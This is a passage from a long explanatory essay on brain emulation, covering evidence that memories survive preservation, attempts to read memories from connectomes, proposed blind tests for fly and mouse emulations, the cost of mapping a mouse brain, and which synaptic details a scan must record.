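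The best-known evidence of a memory surviving deep freezing comes from worms. In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*, Vita-More and Barranco (2015) exposed young larvae to benzaldehyde for eight hours. Worms already like this smell, and exposure at that age makes them like it more as adults. A day later, the researchers vitrified some of the worms, cooling them so fast that no ice formed, and rewarmed them after half an hour in liquid nitrogen. They froze others slowly and kept them at −80 °C for two weeks. Nearly all the vitrified worms survived, compared with about a fifth of the slowly frozen ones.

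Once the worms were adults, the researchers placed them in the middle of a dish marked from −6 to +6, with benzaldehyde at the +6 end. Among worms that were not cooled, trained ones averaged 4.23 and untrained ones 1.34. Trained worms that had been vitrified or slowly frozen scored about as high as trained worms that had not been cooled.

These scores are averages over groups of worms, and this kind of learning depends on a single pair of neurons. One sentence in the results reports no difference between trained and untrained worms after slow freezing, but it contradicts the rest of the paper and is probably an error. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which shares an author with the worm study, acknowledges that no independent team has replicated it. Barranco, Cabo-Ruiz and Risco (2023), in *Use of fine capillaries for cryopreservation of Caenorhabditis elegans by vitrification*, also report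 that memory survived, but Barranco worked on both studies.

Cold can also slow forgetting. In *Icing Worms to Prolong Memory*, Tran reports that worms remembered a smell about eight times longer when researchers kept them on ice. This probably doesn't explain Vita-More and Barranco's earlier result, because the iced worms forgot quickly once they warmed up, and Vita-More and Barranco's worms lived at normal temperatures for days between revival and testing.

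The main limitation for emulation is that these worms were revived. Vita-More and Barranco could not tell whether the memory had survived as a change in the synapses or as some more fragile chemical state. A living worm can use either, but the builder of an emulation has only a scan, and vitrified tissue can be hard to scan. According to *Honey I shrunk the brain*, cooling without ice dehydrates brain tissue so severely that in earlier images researchers could see synapses but could not trace the neurons' branches.

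Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation avoids much of this problem by fixing the brain chemically before cooling it. *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize* (Hayworth, 2019) credits it with preserving the synaptic connections of an entire large mammal's brain. But nobody can revive a chemically fixed animal and have it choose between smells, so the only way to find out whether its memory survived is to read the memory from the scan or run an emulation.

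Indirect evidence suggests that memories would survive. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, point out that patients keep their long-term memories after surgeons cool them until the brain's electrical activity stops. Drugs that block protein synthesis disrupt a new memory if an animal receives them around the time of training, but do not affect recall if it receives them six or more days later. An established memory therefore seems to depend on some fairly stable structure, which a good fixative might preserve.

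### Where learning changes the brain

Researchers know which synapses to examine in the fly. Each smell activates a different small set of Kenyon cells, neurons in the mushroom body that number about 2,000 on each side of the brain. If a fly receives an electric shock while smelling something, other neurons release dopamine near the active cells' outputs. The dopamine weakens the synapses from those Kenyon cells to output neurons that favour approach, so the fly later avoids the smell. A reward weakens synapses onto output neurons that favour avoidance.

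A researcher with a fly's connectome could use this to guess what the fly had learned. The Kenyon cells that respond to a smell vary from fly to fly, but only two synapses separate the antenna from the mushroom body, so the researcher could trace which cells respond to each smell in that fly. They could then compare the two sets of output synapses to see which looked weaker. But a synapse can release less of its transmitter without getting smaller, so a weakened synapse might look normal under an electron microscope.

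Researchers look in mice for engrams, the physical traces of particular memories. In a 2012 experiment, researchers labelled neurons in the hippocampus that were active while mice learned to fear a place, and later made the mice recall the fear by stimulating those neurons with light. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report that other teams have since erased selected memories, linked separate ones and created memories of events that never happened. These experiments show that particular groups of neurons can control whether an animal remembers something.

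Learning also leaves physical signs. The review *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* describes an experiment in which mice learned to fear something. Afterwards, synapses between hippocampal neurons that had been active during the learning were larger and more densely packed than synapses involving inactive neurons. *Arc-driven mGRASP highlights CA1 to CA3 synaptic engrams* (Murthy, Somatakis and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find such synapses. Researchers put half of a fluorescent protein on each side of the synapse, and the protein glows only where the two halves meet.

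But the experimenters labelled the cells while the mouse was learning, and they knew what it had learned. Someone given an unlabelled scan would have to find the engram among millions of neurons and then work out what the memory was about. The hippocampus is many synapses away from the eyes and ears, so tracing a neuron's inputs back to something the mouse saw or heard would be much harder than in the fly. An emulation might avoid this problem, because its builder would not need to know what any memory is about if the copied synapses have the right effects.

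### Reading a song from a finch's brain

Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who later helped lead the mapping of the fly's brain, proposed in 2009 that researchers could try to read a memory from a connectome. His example was the zebra finch's song, which varies between individuals and would also be a good test of an emulation. In HVC, a region of the male's brain, some neurons fire one short burst at the same moment in every performance. If each group of neurons sets off the next, most of the connections between them should run from earlier neurons to later ones. A researcher could then recover the sequence, without having heard the bird, by finding the order that best fits that pattern. Turning the sequence into sounds would also require knowing the connections from HVC to the region that drives the vocal muscles.

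For years, electron microscopes could image only volumes a few hundred micrometres across, too small to follow HVC's neurons through the whole region. According to MRC LMB's laboratory page *Joergen Kornfeld*, there is still no clear understanding of how connections encode even the simplest behaviours.

The attempt could fail even if the song is in the brain's wiring. The timing might come from loops through several regions, in which case HVC's own connections would have no clear order. A finch also remembers both the song it copied and how to sing its own, and the two memories may be stored in different places. TheScienceBreaker's *How Does Memory Guide Learning?* describes researchers who implanted a memory of song timing by controlling signals from a region called NIf to HVC. The birds later sang with that timing, and the researchers concluded that the memory lay beyond the pathway they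 stimulated.

### A prize for reading a memory

Kenneth Hayworth, one of Eon's critics, founded a community called Aspirational Neuroscience to encourage this kind of work. It offers $100,000 to whoever first reads a "non-trivial" memory from a connectome alone. Zeleznikow-Johnston's *The Memory Decoding Challenge* gives a finch's own song and the route a rat had learned through a maze as examples that would qualify. Scar tissue that reveals an old brain injury would not count, because it shows almost nothing about what the animal experienced. An emulation that reproduced its source animal's learned behaviour would also win, but the organisers chose a task that shouldn't require emulation.

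Progress has been slow. In the founding document, Hayworth planned four smaller awards of $25,000 every year for ten years, but by March 2025 the organisers had given them in only two years, 2019 and 2023. One went to researchers who found that the size of a synapse in the cortex is proportional to its strength. The main prize was still on offer in December 2025, when Middlebrooks (2025) published the panel discussion *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* No one appears to have won it since.

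Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that the case for brain preservation will be weaker if determined researchers keep failing to win. That is reasonable, but failure would be weaker evidence against emulation, because a good emulation could use its memories without anyone understanding how they are stored, just as a brain does. Success would also prove less than it seems to, because researchers might identify a memory from something that plays no part in remembering. For example, neurons that took part in learning might keep a harmless chemical mark. An emulation could leave out the mark and still behave correctly, but one that copied only the mark would remember nothing.

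### What neuroscientists expect

A 2016 review, *What is memory?*, said there was a "clear consensus" that engrams are stored in specific groups of synapses. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024 to test this, 70.5 per cent agreed that lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths are the main basis of long-term memory, but respondents did not agree on which features of a synapse would have to be measured. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, had already concluded that most studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence is lacking.

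Respondents were much less sure that anyone could recover a memory. They gave a median probability of 41 per cent that an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions would contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, so few were close to the median. The median was 30 per cent among specialists in engrams and 50 per cent among other neuroscientists, but with so few specialists the difference could be due to chance.

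Survey respondents also estimated the probability that an emulation could, in theory, reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40 per cent if researchers had a structural map of the animal's brain but recordings only from other members of its species, and 62 per cent if they had also recorded from the animal itself. Emulating a human volunteer would be closer to the first case.

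Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The medians were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are very rough. The answer options jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then 2150, so a respondent who expected a human emulation in 2112 would have had to choose 2125. The survey closed in October 2024, so its respondents could not account for later advances in AI.

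The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only 12 per cent of the specialists and 7 per cent of the others replied. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many people took part because of strong views about emulation. Two of the survey's co-authors have a stake in the subject, since Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes brain preservation and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of it. Still, the results are useful evidence that many neuroscientists take the possibility of emulation seriously and that their field has not settled the question.

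### A blind test

Tests on trained animals could provide much better evidence than opinion. Suppose testers toss a coin for each of eight flies. If it lands heads, they shock the fly with smell A but not with smell B. If it lands tails, they reverse the smells. Every fly smells both odours for the same length of time and receives the same number of shocks, so stress or injury cannot reveal which smell it learned to avoid. They also vary which smell comes first.

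A day or more later, once the memory has had time to settle, the testers preserve the brains and give them to the builder without revealing the results of the coin tosses. The builder returns eight emulations. The testers place each in a virtual maze with smell A down one arm and smell B down the other, and record which smell it avoids. An emulation with no memory of the training has an even chance of being right, so the chance that all eight choose correctly is (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. Emulations that all avoided smell A, perhaps because flies naturally dislike it, would be right only about half the time.

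The testers should toss a separate coin for each fly even though this may produce an uneven split. If they trained exactly four flies each way, a builder who knew that could make four of the emulations avoid each smell. The chance of getting all eight right by luck would then be 1 in 70.

Testers who demanded a perfect score could reject a good method, because living animals make mistakes too. According to *Fear conditioning in invertebrates*, researchers usually study learning in groups of flies or worms, so testers would first need to measure how consistently a single trained fly chooses. If it avoids the right smell 80 per cent of the time, eight perfect emulations tested once each would all choose correctly only 17 per cent of the time. If the testers instead ran each emulation 11 times from the same starting state and counted its majority choice, all eight would score correctly about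 91 per cent of the time.

Repetition does not help if a fly never learned the association. The testers could check each fly before preserving its brain, but a fly that had learned nothing would still pass that check half the time. Testing 16 flies and allowing up to two mistakes would make a good method less likely to fail because one fly had not learned. The chance of passing by luck would be about 1 in 480, lower than if the test required eight correct results out of eight.

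The test also needs untrained controls. These flies would receive the same smells and shocks but at separate times, so they would have no reason to link the two. The builder should not know which brains are controls. A builder who assumed that every brain contained one of the two memories might exaggerate a slight imbalance between synapses until the emulation made a firm choice. The controls would reveal this, because their emulations would also show strong preferences where living controls show little or none.

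A separate group could try to decode the memories from the same scans without building any emulations. Comparing their results with the emulations' choices, and with a test of new learning, would help locate a fault:

| Decoders identify the memory? | Emulation chooses correctly? | Emulation learns anew? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes or no | The scan contains the memory, but the model fails to turn it into behaviour |
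| No | Yes | Yes | The emulation uses a memory that nobody yet knows how to read |
| Yes | Yes | No | The rules for changing synapses are wrong or missing, or the builder decoded the memory and scripted the choice |
| No | No | Yes | The memory did not survive preservation, the scan missed it, or the model cannot use it |

### Learning something new

An emulation can recall an old memory even if its synapses never change, so the choice test does not measure how it learns. To test learning, testers would train the emulation to avoid a third smell, then reverse the original lesson by pairing shocks with the smell that used to be safe. They would compare how many shocks it needed with how many living flies need. The virtual fly of March 2026 had almost no plasticity, so it could not have passed this test.

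A builder might be able to pass the test by adding a simple rule that weakens whichever synapses are active during a shock. Testers can detect such a rule because real memories behave in more complicated ways. In worms, training sessions separated by rests produce a much longer-lasting memory than continuous training. *Insulin Signaling and Dietary Restriction Differentially Influence the Decline of Learning* reports that blocking protein production abolished the memory at 16 hours but had no effect immediately after training. With a simple rule, the memory would probably last equally long after either kind of training. If testers trained copies of one emulation in both ways, the copy that had rests should remember for longer, as real animals do.

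The emulation would also need time to sleep. *Sleep is required to consolidate odor memory and remodel olfactory synapses* describes worms that learned to ignore an attractive smell for up to 24 hours. Keeping the memory depended on sleeping after training, so an emulated worm that remembered just as well without that sleep would be unfaithful.

After the new lessons, the testers should check whether the emulation still has the memories it should have kept. Artificial neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, and an emulation with inaccurate learning rules might do the same. A human emulation with this fault might wake with its memories intact and then lose them as it learned.

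### From a smell to a life story

When a fly has learned which of two smells to avoid, testers can check its memory for one bit of information. A person's memory of a wedding combines people, places, feelings and the order of events, and the person can describe it and connect it with other memories. A method might therefore preserve a strong association in the fly's mushroom body but lose most of what a person remembers about a wedding.

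Hayworth's best reason for expecting more is that mammals seem to use much the same mechanism for many kinds of memory. The hippocampus stores events, the striatum habits and skills, and the amygdala emotional associations, but all three are thought to learn largely by strengthening and weakening synapses on tiny protrusions called dendritic spines. If that is right, preserving one kind of memory in a mouse would be fair evidence that the others had survived too. A success with flies would justify much less confidence, because their mushroom bodies are organised very differently.

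Age is another difference. The review *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* counts any memory at least seven days old as remote. A 70-year-old's memory of starting school is more than 3,000 times as old. It may also be stored in a different part of the brain, since neuroscientists think the cortex gradually takes over memories that first depended on the hippocampus. Preserving a week-old memory would therefore not show that a method can preserve one that is decades old.

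The emulation also has to keep its memories once it is running. Hayworth describes two ways a brain might hold a memory for life. Some spines may remain stable for decades, or spines may appear and disappear while the network keeps reinforcing the overall pattern. If brains rely on the second process, small errors in the emulation's rules for changing synapses could slowly erase memories that the scan had captured perfectly. Testers could look for this by running an emulated fly for 60 simulated years, but they would have no living fly of that age to compare it with.

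## The mouse as the last stage before a human

A mouse has a cortex and a hippocampus, both of which a human emulation would have to get right. Insects have neither, and a larval fish has only rough counterparts. A mouse can learn its way around a maze and find a new route when someone blocks the old one. It recognises mice it has met before and spends more time sniffing strangers. While it sleeps, cells in its hippocampus often fire in the same order as they did while it was exploring.

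Mice also respond to many of the same drugs as people. Diazepam makes an anxious mouse bolder, caffeine keeps it awake, and isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas also used on human patients, makes it unconscious. Testers could try these drugs on a mouse emulation first, then run much the same tests on a human one.

Building a mouse emulation also starts to resemble building a human one. Zanichelli and colleagues call the mouse the first animal for which builders must infer how neurons behave from their structure, because no foreseeable method could record the whole brain.

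### A cubic millimetre of cortex

The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The MICrONS consortium published it in April 2025 after nine years' work, according to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025). Before scanning the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse's visual cortex, in 14 sessions over six days. Researchers can therefore compare wiring with activity in the same animal, which they can't do with any of the complete fly maps.

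Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small part of its output. By January 2025 they had corrected just over 1,700 axons, the long branches that carry a neuron's signals to other cells. If each axon belongs to a different neuron, that is about 1.4 per cent of the neurons. Even a model built from a perfect map of the cube could not run as the tissue did in the mouse, because much of the tissue's input came from neurons outside the cube, and a modeller has to invent that input.

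Two projects each aim to map up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3 per cent of the whole. Both began under a $150 million programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023. Harvard leads one, a $33 million effort to map part of the hippocampus. Changes in the agency's priorities seem to have disrupted that project's funding in early 2025, although the technical work appears to be continuing. The other project, at the Allen Institute in Seattle, follows the loop that connects the cortex with the basal ganglia and thalamus. The team plans to use two electron microscopes over five years.

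Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. Scaling up the Allen project in proportion gives about 90, so they seem to assume that the microscopes would be faster or used more of the time.

No one has come close to a complete map of a mouse's brain. Gil (2026), in *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*, quotes Google as calling the new map of a male fly's nervous system the largest brain map by number of neurons. That map has 166,000 neurons, and a mouse's brain has more than 400 times as many. Laboratories already image whole mouse brains, but in much less detail. Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics' *Brain-Wide Anatomy at Synaptic Resolution* describes a microscope that images an entire expanded brain at a resolution of 300 to 350 nanometres, typically with a few hundred neurons labelled. These images show where long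 axons run, but they are too coarse to trace every neuron and its synapses.

### The price of a whole map

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of a complete mouse connectome. Schons gives the main figures in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Mouse neurons are large and heavily branched, so a person may need 40 hours or more to proofread one, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron.

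Schons, who led the project that produced Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, found the idea of brain emulation absurd when he first saw these numbers. He changed his mind partly because of PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research trained on thousands of verified neurons to recognize what a real one looks like. When the software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores how biologically plausible the result is and rejects many of the mistakes that people used to correct. Schons says the program reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

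If that saving held for a whole brain, Wellcome's proofreading bill would fall to about $90 million to $260 million, roughly the cost of imaging. Schons puts the program's rate at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. Assuming he means an hour of human work, proofreading a brain of 450 cubic millimetres would still take 6.7 million hours, or a year's work for about 3,300 people.

E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, gives each neuron its own combination of 18 proteins as a barcode. Software can then match two fragments of a neuron even if the branch between them is missing. In a test on mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with a single colour. The test covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or 1/45,000 of the mouse's brain.

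E11 Bio says proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of a connectome's cost. But its version of Wellcome's figures also includes $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace the neurons automatically, which cheaper proofreading would not reduce. With imaging and the reduced proofreading bill, the total would still be $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion.

Schons's estimates are much lower. He puts the first map at $100 million in one place and in the "low hundreds of millions" in another, and each later map at tens of millions. Imaging and computing would also have to get cheaper to reach those prices. Schons hopes expansion microscopy will let laboratories replace electron microscopes with ordinary light microscopes. That may well happen, but nobody has yet shown that the method works for a whole mouse brain, and his higher figure is easier to defend.

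### A digital twin of the visual cortex

The most accurate models of mouse brain activity don't use a wiring map. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 model by Wang and colleagues, of a kind neuroscientists call a digital twin. Wang's team showed films to mice, recorded about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex for 900 minutes, and trained an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's activity.

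The network has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's pupil to work out what image falls on its retina. Another tracks the mouse's state from measurements such as its running speed. Both feed into a central network, the core, which captures general features of how the visual cortex processes films. The last part converts the core's activity into a prediction for each recorded neuron.

The team trained the core on data from eight mice. For a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and trained only the parts around it. The resulting twin predicted the responses of the mouse's neurons better than a network trained from scratch on that mouse's data. It also predicted responses to kinds of images that were not in its training data, and its artificial neurons responded most strongly to the same orientations and positions as the real ones.

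The twin is still a simulation. The units in its core don't correspond to particular neurons in the mouse, and the connections between them came from training. The same core works for many mice, which makes it useful but also shows that it isn't a copy of any one mouse's circuits. The twin also can't behave like a mouse, because running speed is one of its inputs and has to come from a real mouse.

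### Models with inferred wiring

Other teams start from the neurons and fill in the missing wiring with statistics. The Allen Institute's 2020 model covers a column of mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones that keep the edges from distorting the activity. The modellers estimated how often each type of neuron connects to each other type, generated connections at those rates, and adjusted the connection strengths until the firing resembled electrode recordings. Some of the model's predictions about the cortex's wiring later proved correct.

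But the electrical currents in the model's layers did not match those in real mice, so researchers had to adjust the connections again and add feedback from other brain areas. A model can fire at the right rate even when its connection strengths are wrong, because many combinations of strengths produce similar firing.

The Blue Brain Project used a similar approach for part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its software placed neurons in a virtual volume, connected them where their branches came close, and then removed connections until the synapse density was realistic. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this makes a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense", which is different from mapping a real one.

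A supercomputer can run far larger models of this kind. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion simple neurons, as many as in a human brain. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, although MRI cannot show individual neurons, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. A mouse's whole cortex is much smaller, with about 8.6 million neurons. Schons estimates that simulating the entire mouse brain would need only about 20 current graphics processors if the neurons were as simple as possible.

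A whole-cortex simulation would not be an emulation if its wiring were inferred, however many neurons it had. Suppose a mouse has learned which arm of a maze contains water. If the memory depends on particular synapses having become stronger or weaker, a modeller who draws synapses at random from the right distribution will lose it, even if the simulation produces realistic brain waves and sleeps like a mouse.

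### Eon's two-year plan

The Decoder reported a two-year deadline for Eon Systems' mouse emulation, which falls in about March 2028, although Andregg gave no date for a mouse in the fly announcement. ForkLog quotes Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as calling the step from fly to mouse "a matter of scale". According to Startbase, Eon is collecting wiring data and recordings of neural activity. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İlk kez bir canlının beyni bilgisayara yüklendi* adds that the company has begun using expansion microscopy.

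The map alone would probably take longer than two years. Schons's optimistic estimate is about five years. The US programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

Imaging might not stop Eon. In one demonstration of expansion microscopy, a team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace every neuron. At that speed, one microscope would need more than 300 years to image a whole brain. But the microscope already used to image whole expanded brains collects data about 55 times as fast. If engineers could give it the necessary resolution without slowing it down, six such microscopes could image a mouse brain in about a year. Eon would then have a year left to trace the neurons, do the equivalent of 3,300 person-years of proofreading, build the model and test it.

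Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, but says it could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer. His forecast assumes that someone first succeeds with an animal with fewer than a million neurons, which he expects to take three to eight years. The Allen Institute gave the same range for flies and zebrafish in May 2026, but it was reporting on a survey that Schons led, so its estimate is not independent of his. The survey is unlikely to be biased against Eon, because Eon's Philip Shiu is one of its five authors.

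Wissner-Gross is right that a mouse is a bigger version of the same problem for slicing, imaging and tracing, which work in much the same way in flies and mice. Setting the model's parameters is different. Eon's fly model gives every synapse the same basic strength, and Muñoz Arias found that similar models do not respond to sugar under the feet. No one has shown that such a simple rule works in a mammal. Eon also plans to scan the mouse's body, which makes sense given the shortcuts in its virtual fly, but this would add a spinal cord with about 8 million neurons.

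By March 2028, Eon could probably simulate 70 million simple neurons in a virtual mouse's body, with inferred wiring wherever the map was missing. A video of the simulation might be impressive, and many journalists would no doubt call it an uploaded mouse in their headlines. Outsiders should ask how much of the wiring came from a single mouse, and how much of that wiring had been proofread. Based on the published figures, a faithful emulation by then is very unlikely.

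### A test battery

Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard tests for a mouse emulation and suggest virtual tasks such as foraging, meeting other mice and escaping predators. A tester would also want tests that depend on what happened to one particular mouse. Each additional map costs tens of millions of dollars, so testers cannot afford the ten or twenty animals they might use with flies and have to learn as much as possible from one or two mice.

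| Test | With living mice, before the scan | What the emulation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Neural activity | Record the source mouse's cortex and, with electrodes, deeper regions; withhold the results from the builder | Show similar activity in response to new images |
| Silencing | Switch off a patch of cortex during a task | Make similar mistakes when testers silence the same patch |
| Odour lessons | Teach the source mouse which smell in each of 20 pairs earns water | Choose correctly in at least 16 pairs |
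| Maze | Teach the source mouse a route to water | Follow the route, and find a detour when testers block it |
| Timed blink | Train the source mouse to blink a set time after a light | Blink after the same delay |
| Social memory | House the source mouse with companions | Treat their smells differently from those of strangers |
| Sleep | Record normal sleep and sleep after a period of enforced waking | Fall asleep unprompted, and sleep more deeply after being kept awake |
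| Drugs | Measure responses to several doses | Respond in similar ways at similar doses |

For the odour lessons, testers would toss a coin for each pair, as in the fly memory test, but one animal would get all the lessons. An emulation would pass if it got at least 16 of the 20 pairs right. One that remembers nothing has about a 1 in 170 chance of passing. If the living mouse chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, a perfect emulation would pass about 96 per cent of the time. Testers would first have to check that a mouse can remember 20 lessons at once.

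In the timed blink test, a puff of air follows a light after a fixed delay, and the mouse learns to close its eye just before the puff. This learning depends on the cerebellum, which contains most of a mouse's neurons but which the largest recordings of mouse neurons leave out. Testers could choose the delay at random so that the emulation's builder could not guess it.

In the drug test, the builder may change only what the drug is known to change. Isoflurane strengthens inhibitory signals at many synapses, among other effects. If the builder makes those changes, the emulation should stop responding and its cortex should produce the slow waves that occur in an anaesthetised mouse. The Blue Brain team reproduced activity from both awake and anaesthetised animals, but used different settings for each. A stricter test would use a drug the builder had not prepared for. If an emulated mouse could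 suffer, testers would also have to justify the drugs and the lost sleep.

As a control, the builder should replace the emulation's wiring with inferred wiring, while keeping the same number of connections between each pair of cell types. The altered version might still sleep and respond to isoflurane. If it also remembered the odours and the blink, the memories must have come from somewhere other than the scan.

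A high score for neural activity should not make up for failures on other tests. Wang and colleagues' digital twin would probably predict activity in the visual cortex better than any early emulation, because they trained it to do that, but it could not take most of the other tests.

### What a pass would show with 1 per cent recorded

A recording of a million neurons in the mouse's upper cortex covers roughly 12 per cent of the neurons in the cortex and none of the 61 million elsewhere in the brain. An emulation that matched the recording could still be wrong almost anywhere else.

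Electrodes can sample more widely. Ta Nea's *Ανατροπή στη νευροεπιστήμη* (2026) describes a project in which 12 laboratories recorded more than 620,000 neurons across 279 regions in 139 mice. Each mouse turned a small wheel to move a circle to the middle of a screen, and sometimes the circle was so faint that the mouse had to rely on experience. The researchers found decision-related activity throughout the brain, including in regions that neuroscientists had linked only to movement.

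The project recorded an average of about 4,500 neurons per mouse, which would be 16 per region if spread evenly over 279 regions. If the emulation gets all 16 right in one region, and errors are independent, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that it is wrong about fewer than 17 per cent of the region's neurons. They would notice if the region were badly broken, but could easily miss smaller faults. Pooling data from many mice would help, but would test whether the emulation resembled a typical mouse rather than the particular mouse it was meant to copy.

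Most of the evidence about the unrecorded neurons would therefore have to come from behaviour, sleep and drugs. Some invented numbers illustrate how much these tests could add. Suppose a new method has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, and a sound method passes 90 per cent of the time. Half of the unsound methods have faults in the recorded cortex, where the recordings detect 90 per cent of them. The other half have faults elsewhere, which the recordings miss entirely. Passing the recording test alone would raise the chance that the method is sound to 29 per cent. If the other tests detected 70 per cent of the faults elsewhere, and a sound method still had a 90 per cent chance of passing all the tests, passing them all would raise the chance that the method is sound to 53 per cent.

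The 70 per cent figure is the most open to dispute. A fault in the cerebellum would probably spoil the timed blink, and one in the brainstem might disrupt sleep or breathing. But real mice can behave almost normally after losing some of their neurons, so an emulation might also pass the battery of tests with a modest fraction of its neurons wrong. Testers could measure this by damaging copies of the emulation, one region at a time, and checking how much damage it takes to make them fail. If a copy still passes with a fifth of the neurons in its hippocampus scrambled, a pass by the original doesn't rule out errors of that size.

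## What biological detail a scan must record

If an emulated mouse forgets what it learned about odours, the builder can't tell why from the failure alone. The model might lack peptides, have the wrong ion channels, or treat an inhibitory neuron as an excitatory one. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which of these details an emulation needs, and surveyed neuroscientists could not agree even on which features of a synapse researchers would have to measure.

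Researchers can use animal emulations to find out by experiment which biological details a scan must record. They build one version of the model with a certain detail and one without it, give both the same tests, and look for tests that only the more detailed version passes.

A scan has to record only the details that the model needs and the builder can't infer. For example, if all neurons of one type have much the same ion channels, a builder who recognises the type from a neuron's shape can look up its channels.

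### Electrical synapses and the giant fibre

In a living fly, an approaching object activates the giant fibre, a large neuron that runs from the brain to the nerve cord. The giant fibre makes a motor neuron fire, and the fly jumps. In the network that Minnick and colleagues built from a female fly's wiring, the giant fibre fired as it should but the motor neuron did not. Their map shows only 13 chemical synapses between the two cell types, or 0.5 per cent of the motor neuron's input. Living flies also have gap junctions there, which the map leaves out.

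The researchers therefore added a connection by hand on each side of the body. The motor neuron began to respond when this connection was as strong as 104 synapses, and at 208 it fired once for every spike of the giant fibre. So the model needs a strong connection there, though perhaps not one that imitates an electrical current. A scan would have to show where the gap junctions are and roughly how strong they are.

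The same network had another fault that was harder to notice. A smell activates 5 to 10 per cent of a real fly's Kenyon cells, the mushroom body neurons that store memories of smells, but activated 68 per cent of the model's. The main cause was a group of excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe, the fly's first relay station for smells. In living flies, these neurons excite their targets largely through electrical synapses, which the model lacks. The model also treats all their chemical synapses as fully excitatory. When the researchers reduced those synapses to 15 per cent of their original strength, a typical smell activated about 7 per cent of the Kenyon cells.

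The flies that found 95 per cent of the odour sources had the uncorrected synapses, so a builder who tested only foraging would have concluded that the fault didn't matter. It showed up in a learning test, when Minnick and colleagues gave 20 uncorrected virtual flies a punishment signal without any smell. All 20 then turned away from the smell as if they had learned to avoid it. With the corrected synapses, all 20 still went to the source after punishment without the smell, and none did after punishment paired with it.

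Weakening one class of synapse could make up for electrical synapses missing from the model, for chemical synapses that release less transmitter than the model assumes, or for both. Someone would have to measure those synapses in a fly to find out which missing detail caused the fault.

### Pitfalls of the method

A component can matter even when removing it alone changes little. The excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe come in eleven types. Silencing any one of ten types left 66 to 68 per cent of the Kenyon cells active, which is almost no change, and silencing the eleventh left 50 per cent active. Silencing all eleven together left only 3 per cent active, far below the 40 per cent predicted by adding up the separate effects.

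Missing details could interact in the same way, so builders should also test combinations. Six candidate details, each either included or left out, give 2⁶ = 64 versions of a model. Testing all of them is practical for a fly, whose model runs on ordinary hardware, but much less so for a mouse.

Tuning a model to recordings can also hide a missing detail, because other parameters shift to compensate. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares networks fitted to electrical recordings, including some from mice. On ordinary trials left out of the fitting, a generic network matched the recordings better than one with spikes and separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. But the more biological network better predicted what happened when researchers used light to interfere with the circuit. To test whether a detail matters, a builder should therefore tune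 models with and without it equally well, then compare them under conditions that neither was tuned to.

### Excitation and inhibition

A neuron's effect on its targets depends largely on which neurotransmitter it releases, and people can't reliably tell this from electron microscope images of a fly. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to identify which of six transmitters a synapse uses from a cube of the image 640 nanometres wide around it. They trained it on neurons whose transmitter earlier experiments had established. The network relied on subtle cues, such as the gap between the two cells looking brighter at synapses that use acetylcholine, the fly's main excitatory transmitter.

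On neurons it had not seen, the network identified the correct transmitter at 87 per cent of synapses. A vote across each neuron's synapses gave the correct transmitter for 94 per cent of neurons. That is a large achievement, since researchers knew the transmitters of only about 700 of the 7,000 cell types in the central brain. But if errors at different synapses were independent, a vote across 31 synapses would be wrong less than once in a million times. The network must therefore be misclassifying some neurons as a whole, and more images of the same kind won't correct that.

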